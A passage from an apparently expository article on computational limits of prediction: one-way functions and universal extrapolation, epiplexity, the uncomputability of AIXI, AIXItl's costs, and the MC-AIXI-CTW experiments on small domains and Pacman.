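| Wrong guesses on such a sequence | order $\log n$ | order $\log n$ |
| Extra loss on a random source whose probabilities are easy to estimate | no useful bound proved | order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ |

The times in the table are upper bounds. For an arbitrary 100-bit string, the bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is around $2^{200}$ steps, or $10^{60}$. The polynomial bound for easy sequences can still be impractically large, because it includes a factor of $2^{2|p|}$ for the program $p$ that generates the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, that factor is about $10^{602}$.

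Filan and colleagues also used the diagonal argument to prove that no polynomial-time program can closely approximate either prior on all strings. The sequence built against such a program would be computable in polynomial time, so the loss bound would allow only about $\log n$ errors on it.

A polynomial-time predictor exists for a smaller class of sources. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 construction by Vladimir Vovk that requires a time limit chosen in advance. It covers sources for which the probabilities of the first $n$ bits depend on only about $\log n$ bits of program. With $\log_2 n$ bits, there are only $n$ programs to compare. A source that contains a long secret key falls outside this class because the number of possible keys doubles with each added bit.

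### One-way functions and universal extrapolation

Whether such a source can be predicted faster than by trying every key depends, in general, on whether one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. More precisely, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute $f$, but any polynomial-time algorithm given $f(r)$ for a random $n$-bit string $r$ will rarely find an input with that output. For every constant $c$, its probability of success is below $1/n^c$ once $n is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that one-way functions are both necessary and sufficient for private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators.

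Russell Impagliazzo and Levin connected one-way functions to prediction in 1990. They considered every source that a polynomial-time program $G$ can simulate by turning random bits $r$ into data. A universal extrapolator takes the beginning of the data from any such source and efficiently samples a continuation with the right probabilities. They showed that universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) uses a version in which the extrapolator receives the output and returns random bits that could have produced it. These bits, paired with the output, must be almost indistinguishable from real pairs for infinitely many data lengths.

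If no function is one-way, we can predict the next bit of a sequence by inverting the function that takes a position $i$ and random bits $r$ and outputs $i$ together with the first $i$ bits of $G(r)$. This function is easy to calculate, so an efficient algorithm can invert it on typical data. A 1989 result of Impagliazzo and Michael Luby supplies an algorithm that picks almost evenly among all the $r$ that fit. We need this because an ordinary inverter might favour unrepresentative ones. To predict bit $i+1$, we pick $r$ this way many times, run $G$ on each, and count how often bit $i+1$ is 1. If 7,000 of 10,000 repetitions give a 1, the predicted probability is 70%. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026) uses the same step to carry out Bayesian updating in a proof about quantum cryptography.

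The predictor works even when $G$ is unknown. We can choose a program by coin tosses and run it for a limited number of steps, which amounts to a Solomonoff prior with a time limit, and then invert that process. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima built on this idea in 2023 to construct learners that need no prior knowledge of the source. In the simple version of the argument, a source with a $d$-bit program accounts for only a $2^{-d}$ share of what the random process produces. The inverter must therefore fail extremely rarely to be reliable on that source, so the running time grows with $2^d$.

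### A short program that no fast predictor can exploit

For the other direction, suppose that one-way functions exist. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved in 1999 that we can then build a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. *The program is still there* (2026) uses a generator that turns $\ell$ bits into $\ell^2$, so a 256-bit seed gives 65,536 bits of output.

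A predictor with unlimited time that knows the generator can list all $2^{256}$ seeds and guess whichever next bit most of the remaining seeds produce. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds, so the predictor makes at most 256 errors in the whole string. Solomonoff induction does not know the generator, so it must also learn the generator's code. If that code takes 2,000 bits, the limit is about 2,256 errors. A fast predictor makes about 32,768 errors, the same as random guessing.

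Suppose a fast predictor guessed some bit of a pseudorandom generator's output correctly 51% of the time. It would be right only 50% of the time on real coin tosses, so we could tell the two apart by counting its correct guesses over many strings. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. A generator with a random seed is an efficiently samplable source, which a universal extrapolator would be able to predict, so no such extrapolator can exist if pseudorandom generators exist.

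*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves a similar gap for infinite sequences. If one-way functions exist, a fast program can reconstruct some sequences from descriptions a hundredth of their length, yet these sequences look at least half random by a measure based on polynomial-time betting strategies.

Even detecting that a string has a short, fast program is as hard as breaking encryption. Liu and Pass studied time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity $K^t$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within a polynomial time limit $t$. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t$ is computable, because one can stop every program at the limit. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average, meaning that for some polynomial $p$, every fast algorithm computes it incorrectly on at least a $1/p(n)$ fraction of $n$-bit strings.

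The candidate one-way function takes a number $\ell$ and a string of bits, runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t$ steps, and outputs $\ell$ and the result. Anyone who could invert it could find $K^t(z)$ by running the inverter to look for a 1-bit program that outputs $z$, then a 2-bit program, and so on until it finds one. So if $K^t$ is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

Conversely, the output of a pseudorandom generator has a low $K^t$, because the seed and the generator's code are enough to produce it, while a truly random string almost always has a high one. An algorithm that always calculated $K^t$ correctly would tell the two apart, but one that is only usually correct might fail on exactly the pseudorandom strings, which are a tiny fraction of all strings. Liu and Pass solved this problem with a generator that adds only a few bits to the seed and preserves almost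 all of the seed's randomness, so its outputs make up too large a fraction of all strings for the errors to cover them all.

### Whether one-way functions exist

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although most cryptographers believe they do. As *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) points out, a proof would imply that P differs from NP, which is also unproved. If P equaled NP, we could invert any easily calculated function by finding a suitable input one bit at a time.

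A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether universal extrapolation is feasible, because NP problems might still be easy on typical inputs. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) describes turning worst-case into average-case hardness as a central problem of the field. Even average-case hardness might not be enough. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) defines Pessiland, a possible world named by Impagliazzo, as one where NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. Pessiland would have almost no classical cryptography, but universal extrapolation would work there. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, confirm that we do not yet know which of these possibilities is true. The recent proof that VP ≠ VNP does not settle the question either.

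Some of the candidates have become weaker. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, which underlie new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, about $n^{O(\log n)}$ for lattices of a fixed rank. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not currently threaten the standards. Breaking even the smallest versions in use would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also treats the unstructured problems as unbroken, but he warns that researchers often improve the constants in such algorithms. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*,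 recommends also keeping hash-based methods available because they have less structure to exploit. He has a stake in this because his company's technology uses hash functions.

None of this disproves the existence of one-way functions. A single one-way function is enough to rule out universal extrapolation, so universal extrapolation would be possible only if every candidate failed. Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is.

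### Encrypted data and natural data

A secure cipher's output looks random to every fast algorithm without the key, including a trained network. More training data does not help if the key is new, and neither does longer training if the cipher is secure against non-uniform circuits, as is usually assumed. A network may learn the format and length of encrypted messages, but it cannot predict their content noticeably better than chance.

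This limit applies only while the cipher is secure, and an AI system may discover that it is not. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had recovered keys sufficient to forge signatures in two test challenges for HAWK, a proposed signature standard. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), this took a few hours on one server. The same model improved the best attack on a version of AES-128, a widely used cipher, shortened from 10 rounds to 7. The attack requires encrypting $2^{105}$ chosen messages. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that, as of November 28, AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption algorithm.

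The equivalence does not settle whether fast predictors can work well on natural data. It implies that if one-way functions exist, there is some efficiently samplable source on which every fast predictor fails. Language, weather and images need not be such sources, since nobody designed them to hide their regularities. Goldberg and colleagues note that the hardness results concern very broad classes of sources, and that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

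Newer work tries to measure how much structure a time-limited predictor can find in a given source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) selects, from all models that run within a fixed time limit, the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and the data encoded with its help. The information in the model is the epiplexity, and the remaining randomness is the time-bounded entropy. For the pseudorandom string of 65,536 bits, the best fast model is a fair coin, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is about 65,536 bits. Without a time limit, the best model is the generator, with about 2,000 bits of structure and 256 bits of randomness.

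How well a time-limited predictor does can also depend on the order of the data. If $r$ is a random string and $f$ is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, then in classical information theory the pair $r$ and $f(r)$ contains the same information in either order. A fast predictor that sees $r$ first can calculate $f(r)$, but one that sees $f(r)$ first can give the correct $r$ only a negligible probability.

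Epiplexity also helps explain how a model can learn from data that a short program generated, such as games it played against itself. In principle the program contains everything in the data, but a predictor with limited time may be unable to work it out. The amount left to learn depends on what the predictor already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a market simulator. A risk model can learn a great deal from the simulator's output, but that output may have almost no epiplexity for an observer who already has the code. Finzi and colleagues emphasize that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

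## AIXI and its computable version AIXItl

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter first described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It uses the same weighting of programs to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### The definition

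AIXI interacts with an environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. Its goal is to maximize the total reward up to a final cycle $m$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the action in cycle $k$ as

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

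The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is one possible environment, a program that reads actions and writes percepts. The last sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$, over all programs that would have produced the percepts so far and would go on to produce one particular future. This is the universal mixture, usually written $\xi$, which extends the Solomonoff prior to environments that react to actions. The bracket before it is the total reward in that future.

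The rest of the formula is a look-ahead. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent chooses $a_{k+1}$ after it has seen $e_k$, so its plan can depend on what it learns.

For example, suppose an agent can open a left or a right door in each cycle, and only two programs fit its history. In both programs, the left door always gives a reward of 0.6. The right door gives 0 in the first program, which is 3 bits long, and 1 in the second, which is 4 bits long. The programs have weights 1/8 and 1/16, so the right door gives 1 with probability 1/3. Opening it once shows which program is correct.

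| Cycles left | Expected total if left first | Expected total if right first | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.07 | left |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | either |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.53 | right |

With four cycles left, opening the right door first gives a total of 4 with probability 1/3. Otherwise the agent gets nothing in that cycle and 0.6 in each of the other three. The average total is 2.53. AIXI therefore explores when it has enough time left to benefit from what it finds, without a separate rule for exploration.

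If there is no final cycle, the total reward may be infinite. Leike and Hutter therefore multiply the reward in cycle $k$ by a discount factor $\gamma(k)$ that shrinks quickly enough for the sum of the factors to be finite. They also rescale values so that a reward of 1 in every future cycle has a value of 1.

### Why no program can compute AIXI

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's choices. We could then write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment gives reward 0 until the agent first acts differently from the program, and reward 1 in every cycle after that. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture.

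AIXI always acts as the program does, so it never receives a reward in this environment. As it learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, the value it expects eventually falls below $w$. But the environment still has a weight of at least $w$, and any other action there would earn a reward of 1 at every step from then on, so deviating is worth at least $w$. AIXI would therefore have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter's proof works for every universal machine.

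Even a nearly optimal version of AIXI is incomputable on at least some universal machines. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent receives a number $n$ and then chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. The second gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if the $n$-th program halts, and otherwise the environment stops producing percepts. They construct a universal machine that assigns this environment enough weight that the values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8. Any agent that stays within 1/9 of the optimal value must therefore choose correctly for every $n$, and so solves the halting problem.

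### Ties between actions

An ordinary program might still converge on AIXI's choices, but ties are an obstacle. With three cycles left in the example above, both doors are worth exactly 1.8. AIXI may open either door, but detecting the tie is difficult.

With the full mixture, a program can only estimate the two values, and its estimates improve as it runs more environments for longer. The left door may be ahead by a billionth after a million steps, and the right door by even less after a billion. If the true values are equal, the lead can keep changing forever, so a program that follows the higher estimate may never settle on a door. Telling it to open the left door in a tie does not help, because no finite calculation shows that the two estimates have the same limit. With a halting oracle, a program could calculate both values to any accuracy and confirm that they differ if they do, but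 it still could not confirm that they are equal. The values are in $\Delta^0_2$, and Leike and Hutter's rule for exactly optimal choices is one level higher, in $\Delta^0_3$.

They avoid the problem by accepting an agent that is epsilon-optimal, meaning it always stays within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. Such an agent can be limit computable because a program can keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than a fixed amount, so it stops switching once the estimates have almost settled. Little is lost, since the margin can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

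### Rewards in a world that ends

A second obstacle comes from Hutter's original way of extending AIXI to an endless run. Some programs in the mixture stop writing, and Leike and Hutter treat this as the environment coming to an end. For a known environment $\nu$, the original definition and their replacement value a fixed policy at the start as follows, leaving out a constant factor:

$$\text{original: }\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu(e_{1:m})\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma(k)r_k\qquad\text{replacement: }\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\nu(e_{1:k})\,\gamma(k)r_k$$

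Here $\nu(e_{1:m})$ is the probability of a history up to cycle $m$, given the agent's actions. The original formula multiplies the total reward by this probability and then lets $m$ grow without limit. A history that ends has probability zero from then on, so the formula discards all the reward the agent earned before the end.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Another gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. The original formula gives the first action a value of zero, so the agent chooses 0.01 over 1, in effect considering only the futures in which it survives forever.

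This also makes the agent harder to approximate, just as leaving out programs with finite output made the Solomonoff prior harder to approximate. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, even an epsilon-optimal agent of this kind is not limit computable.

The replacement, called the recursive value function, multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it. The first action's reward of 1 then counts toward that action's value. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total, so a program can approximate the weighted sum from below, just as it can approximate the Solomonoff prior.

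| Agent | Exactly optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | $\Delta^0_2$ | computable |
| AIXI, replacement definition | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| AIXI, original definition, fixed final cycle | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| AIXI, original definition, endless run | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |

The levels in the table are upper bounds, so they do not by themselves establish the common claim that exact AIXI is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove that claim for the original definition on an endless run, using a specially designed universal machine. For the replacement definition, they construct one environment in which exactly optimal choices are not limit computable, but for AIXI's own mixture they prove only that exact choices are uncomputable. If ties occurred in only finitely many situations, a program could store the right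 answers for those, and exact AIXI would be limit computable under the replacement definition.

### Whether an ideal has to be limit computable

The history of AIXI does not support Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal must be limit computable to guide practice. AIXI's original definition for an endless run is not limit computable, yet Joel Veness and colleagues published a working approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, in 2011, four years before Leike and Hutter worked out which versions are. An engineer can borrow AIXI's combination of a mixture and look-ahead, and replace the universal mixture with a much smaller one, without needing a program that converges to the ideal.

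An ideal can meet the requirement and still not be useful. Hutter had already noted that AIXI's outputs can be approximated in the limit, but so slowly that this is "of no direct (practical) use". As with Solomonoff induction, no rule determines when to stop the approximation.

An idealized agent can be limit computable and still act badly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Even with an ordinary prior, AIXI may stop exploring too early and never discover a better course of action.

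Leike and Hutter therefore construct a limit-computable agent that explores more, based on Tor Lattimore's BayesExp. The agent estimates how much it could learn about its environment over the coming cycles. If the estimate exceeds a threshold that falls over time, the agent spends several cycles gathering information. Otherwise it takes one nearly optimal AIXI action. With suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the best value still available tends to zero in every computable environment. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap has no shortfall by this measure, because the value it lost is no longer available.

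Limit computability is more useful as a test for faults in a definition. The original AIXI ignored the rewards of a world that ends, which would be a mistake even for an agent with unlimited computing power. This fault also placed AIXI a level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than necessary.

### Learning and planning

Leike distinguishes planning, where the agent knows the true environment and must find a good policy, from learning, where it must work out the environment from its observations. If the environment is known, computable and never ends, and the discount factors are computable, a program can compute an epsilon-optimal policy. AIXI's uncomputability therefore comes from learning, because AIXI considers every program as a possible environment.

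To plan in a known environment, the program looks ahead until the remaining discounted rewards are too small to matter, then searches the finite tree of possible futures. This tree can still be enormous. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before and we want to be within 0.01 of the best value, Leike and Hutter's cut-off is 528 cycles away. With only two actions and two percepts per cycle, the tree then has $4^{528}$ branches, or about $10^{318}$.

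Learning takes both data and computation, and AIXI is efficient only in its use of data. Hutter gives the example of an agent that must decrypt an RSA-encrypted message, given the public key. The rule "factor the key, then decrypt" is short, so AIXI needs little data to learn it, and AIXI's definition doesn't account for how long factoring takes. A real agent with the same data would probably fail.

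In some environments, no amount of data or computation can guarantee that an agent will do well. Hutter describes two environments in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. In one, going left leads to a reward of 1 forever and going right leads to 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Both have short descriptions, but an agent that doesn't know at the start which one it is in can't do well in both. Solomonoff's theorem bounds prediction errors by the complexity of the source alone, but there is no such bound on the rewards an acting agent misses.

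The complexity of planning depends on how much the agent sees and how far ahead it has to plan. In a Markov decision process, the environment is always in one of a listed set of states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In the partially observed version, the agent gets only a signal that several states could produce. All the results below assume the agent knows the full table of probabilities and rewards.

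| What the agent sees | Length of run | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | fixed or endless | find the optimal policy | P-complete |
| A partial signal | fixed, and no longer than the problem's description | does any policy exceed a given expected reward? | PSPACE-complete |
| A partial signal | endless | does any policy exceed a given expected reward? | undecidable |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, shows that finding the best actions in a Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps is P-complete. A program can solve this problem by working backwards from the last step and storing the best value of each state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. P-completeness means that spreading the work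 over many processors probably cannot make it dramatically faster, although very fast parallel methods exist when each action has only one possible outcome.

The result for fully observed processes assumes that the input lists every state. This is infeasible for a hundred yes-or-no variables, which describe about $10^{30}$ states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) explains that, for some very compact descriptions, no algorithm can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the description's size, even if P = NP.

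An agent with only a partial signal must base its actions on everything it has observed. With two possible signals and 100 steps, there are about $10^{30}$ histories to plan for. A program can explore them one at a time, which keeps the problem within PSPACE. Part of the difficulty is that the best policy may be too big to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* restricts the search to policies with a short description, which makes the problem complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class within PSPACE. An algorithm for this version guesses a policy, then checks its expected reward using a subroutine for counting problems.

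Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved the result for endless runs, with both discounted and undiscounted rewards, in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003). With discounting, a program can still approximate the best value as closely as we like by ignoring the distant future. But it cannot always determine whether the best value equals the given threshold or slightly exceeds it, the same difficulty AIXI has with ties. Without discounting, there is no general cut-off, because later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

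### How AIXItl works

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits computing steps per cycle to $t$ and program length to $l$ bits. His first idea was to keep AIXI's formula but include only environments within these limits. The agent would still have to search the whole tree of possible futures, however, and Hutter notes that in chess it would be guaranteed to beat only brute-force programs, which play very poorly in any reasonable time.

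AIXItl searches through policies instead. Each candidate is a program $p$ that reads the history and outputs an action and a number $w$, its estimate of its future reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter admits only programs with a proof that, for every possible history, $w$ is no greater than the program's true expected reward under the mixture $\xi$. Otherwise, a bad program could be selected by outputting a huge number.

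Such proofs are possible even though the true value is uncomputable. The value is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each environment, so a program can calculate part of the sum and output it as an estimate that cannot be too high.

The algorithm also needs a limit $l_P$ on the length of proofs. It works as follows:

1. Check every string of $l_P$ bits to see whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates. Keep the programs with such a proof and discard any longer than $l$ bits.
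2. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history for up to $t$ steps. A program that does not finish in time gets an estimate of zero.
3. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 2.

Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program within the three limits, meaning that in every situation AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that program's. The estimates are proven lower bounds on expected reward under $\xi$, so a higher estimate means a higher guaranteed minimum. But the theorem compares only these estimates, and a cautious program's expected reward may be higher than its estimate.

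### What AIXItl costs and what it leaves out

There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, and each may run for $t$ steps, so a cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. Let $l=100$ and $t=1{,}000{,}000$. Since $2^{100}$ is about $1.27\times10^{30}$, choosing one action takes about $1.3\times10^{36}$ steps. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about $1.3\times10^{18}$ seconds, or 40 billion years, which is almost three times the age of the universe.

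A 100-bit program is very small, about the length of a 12-character word. Each extra bit of allowed program length doubles AIXItl's computation time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle programs only about ten bits longer in the same time. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits uncompressed.

The initial proof search takes even longer, on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than $l$, since a proof about a program has to describe the program. With $l_P=1{,}000$, the search takes about $10^{307}$ steps. His "fastest algorithm" can avoid the factor $2^l$ in each cycle, but it adds an even larger fixed number of steps.

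These figures give the computation needed to try every program, but they do not show that every method of finding a good program needs this much. People train neural networks with billions of weights by adjusting the weights step by step, without trying all the alternatives, though this method has no guarantee comparable to Hutter's. Hutter thought it would almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor $2^l$ while keeping AIXItl universal.

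The guarantee is also weak for programs that act well but cannot justify their actions. Any program could output an estimate of zero, which is always valid, but AIXItl would then choose a program with a higher estimate. To compete, a trained network would need a proof of a high lower bound on its expected reward under $\xi$, and nobody knows how to produce such a proof for a large network. Hutter doubted that a sophisticated program could produce good actions without something like a justification for them, but accepted that it might be impossible to turn that justification into a suitable estimate in a reasonable time.

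AIXItl can switch to a different program in every cycle, so each program must be able to continue what another one started. Hutter compares this to taking over somebody else's chess game halfway through, which is usually much harder than starting a new one.

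## MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that has been run

MC-AIXI-CTW takes seconds on a workstation to choose an action, while AIXItl would need about 40 billion years to choose one by searching programs of up to 100 bits. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) keeps AIXI's combination of a mixture and a look-ahead, and adapts an existing algorithm for each.

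MC-AIXI-CTW computes its mixture with context tree weighting (CTW), a 1995 method for predicting bits that averages over a limited family of models. It looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MC), which samples possible futures instead of listing them all and had already proved effective in computer Go.

### Averaging over prediction trees

The agent encodes its experience as bits and predicts each new bit from the ones just before it. A prediction suffix tree specifies how many recent bits to use. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if it is a 1 and the last two if it is a 0. This gives three contexts (1, 00 and 10), and the agent counts the zeros and ones that follow each. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in a context, the predicted probability of a 1 is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. The probability is therefore 50% in a new context and rises to 83% after two ones.

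Nobody knows in advance which tree suits the data, so the method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$. For $D=2$ there are five: one ignores the context, one uses only the last bit, one always uses the last two bits, and two use the second-to-last bit only when the last bit has a particular value. A tree whose shape takes $n$ bits to describe gets a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler trees count for more, as in the Solomonoff prior. The tree that ignores the context gets 1/2, and the other four get 1/8 each.

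Each extra level of depth squares the number of trees and adds one. There are 26 trees at depth 3, 677 at depth 4 and 458,330 at depth 5. At depth 32, which Veness and colleagues used for their simplest domains, the number of trees has about 760 million digits.

Context tree weighting avoids listing them by storing a single full tree of contexts. For each context it keeps $P_{kt}$, the probability of the bits seen there if no longer context matters, and a weighted probability

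$$P_w=\tfrac12P_{kt}+\tfrac12P_w^{(0)}P_w^{(1)}$$

where $P_w^{(0)}$ and $P_w^{(1)}$ belong to the two contexts that are one bit longer. At the maximum depth, $P_w$ is simply $P_{kt}$. The first term covers the trees that stop at this context and the second covers those that continue. Since each factor in the second term is itself a sum over smaller trees, their product includes every combination of the two.

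For example, given the bits 010101 and a maximum depth of 2, the method uses the first two bits only as context and predicts the last four.

| Context | Bits that followed | $P_{kt}$ | $P_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| last two bits 01 | 0, 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| last two bits 10 | 1, 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| last two bits 00 or 11 | none | 1 | 1 |
| last bit 1 | 0, 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| last bit 0 | 1, 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
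| no context | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3/128 | 21/256 |

Adding up the five trees' contributions separately gives the same total. The tree without context contributes $\tfrac12\times\tfrac{3}{128}$, and the other four contribute $\tfrac18\times\tfrac{9}{64}$ each, for a total of 21/256. If the next bit is a 0, the total becomes 33/512, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 33/512 divided by 21/256, which is 11/14 or about 79%.

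That update changes only three rows of the table, which are the rows for context 01, for context 1 and for no context. At depth $D$, each bit changes $D+1$ rows. At depth 32, the method therefore averages exactly over all those trees by updating 33 rows for each bit.

Veness and colleagues turned this into a model of an environment by including the agent's actions in the context without predicting them, and by giving each bit of the percept its own tree. In their version of Pacman, a percept has 24 bits and the trees are at least 96 levels deep, so each cycle of experience updates about 2,600 contexts. The time per cycle does not increase as the history gets longer, but the memory used does.

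### Sampling the future

A full look-ahead is still far too slow. In Pacman there are four actions and up to $2^{24}$ percepts per cycle, so looking four cycles ahead means considering up to $2^{104}$ futures, or about $2\times10^{31}$. The planner, called ρUCT, instead runs several hundred simulations before each decision:

1. Starting from the current history, it picks actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. At history $h$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest $\hat V(ha)+C\sqrt{\log T(h)/T(ha)}$, where $\hat V$ is the average simulated reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $T$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how much to explore.
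2. After each action it samples a percept from the context trees and updates them as if the percept had really occurred.
3. When it reaches a situation that it has not simulated before, it stores that situation and chooses random actions up to the horizon.
4. It adds the total reward to the averages along the path and undoes the changes to the context trees.

With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values that a full look-ahead would give for the same model. The planner also accounts for what the agent would learn from an action, because the model keeps updating during each simulation. In Pacman, 500 simulations of four cycles each change about 5 million contexts per decision, and undoing those changes takes about as many steps.

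### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small domains and Pacman, using a machine with two quad-core 2.53 GHz processors. The agent started each domain without knowing the rules and first explored to build its model. The researchers then switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles.

In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and finding the gold gives 10. Listening gives −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards that rewards bluffing. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random.

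| Domain | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward | With one-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
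| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are optimal or close to it. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to play scissors, which loses to rock a third of the time, and after each loss to play paper, which beats the repeated rock. The agent achieved this strategy's average of 0.25 per round.

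The last column shows the scores after Veness and colleagues replaced the planner with one that compares only first actions and assumes random behaviour afterwards. The scores barely changed in six of the eight domains. In Extended Tiger the simpler planner failed, because standing up is worthwhile only if sensible actions follow. Its score of −0.97 is about what an agent would get by listening forever.

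Veness and colleagues also compared the agent with two earlier learning algorithms. U-Tree divides histories into states using statistical tests, and Active-LZ builds its model with a method from data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on all the small domains. The comparison is limited because Active-LZ was too slow for tic-tac-toe, and Veness and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree, which completed only about 50,000 cycles in two days of training.

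Pacman was a much larger test, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent received only 16 bits per cycle about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it performed better with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

### What the substitution gives up

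The mixture no longer includes every program. Veness and colleagues state that their agent will do poorly if no tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and will need an impractical amount of experience if only a large tree does. They also consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or audio.

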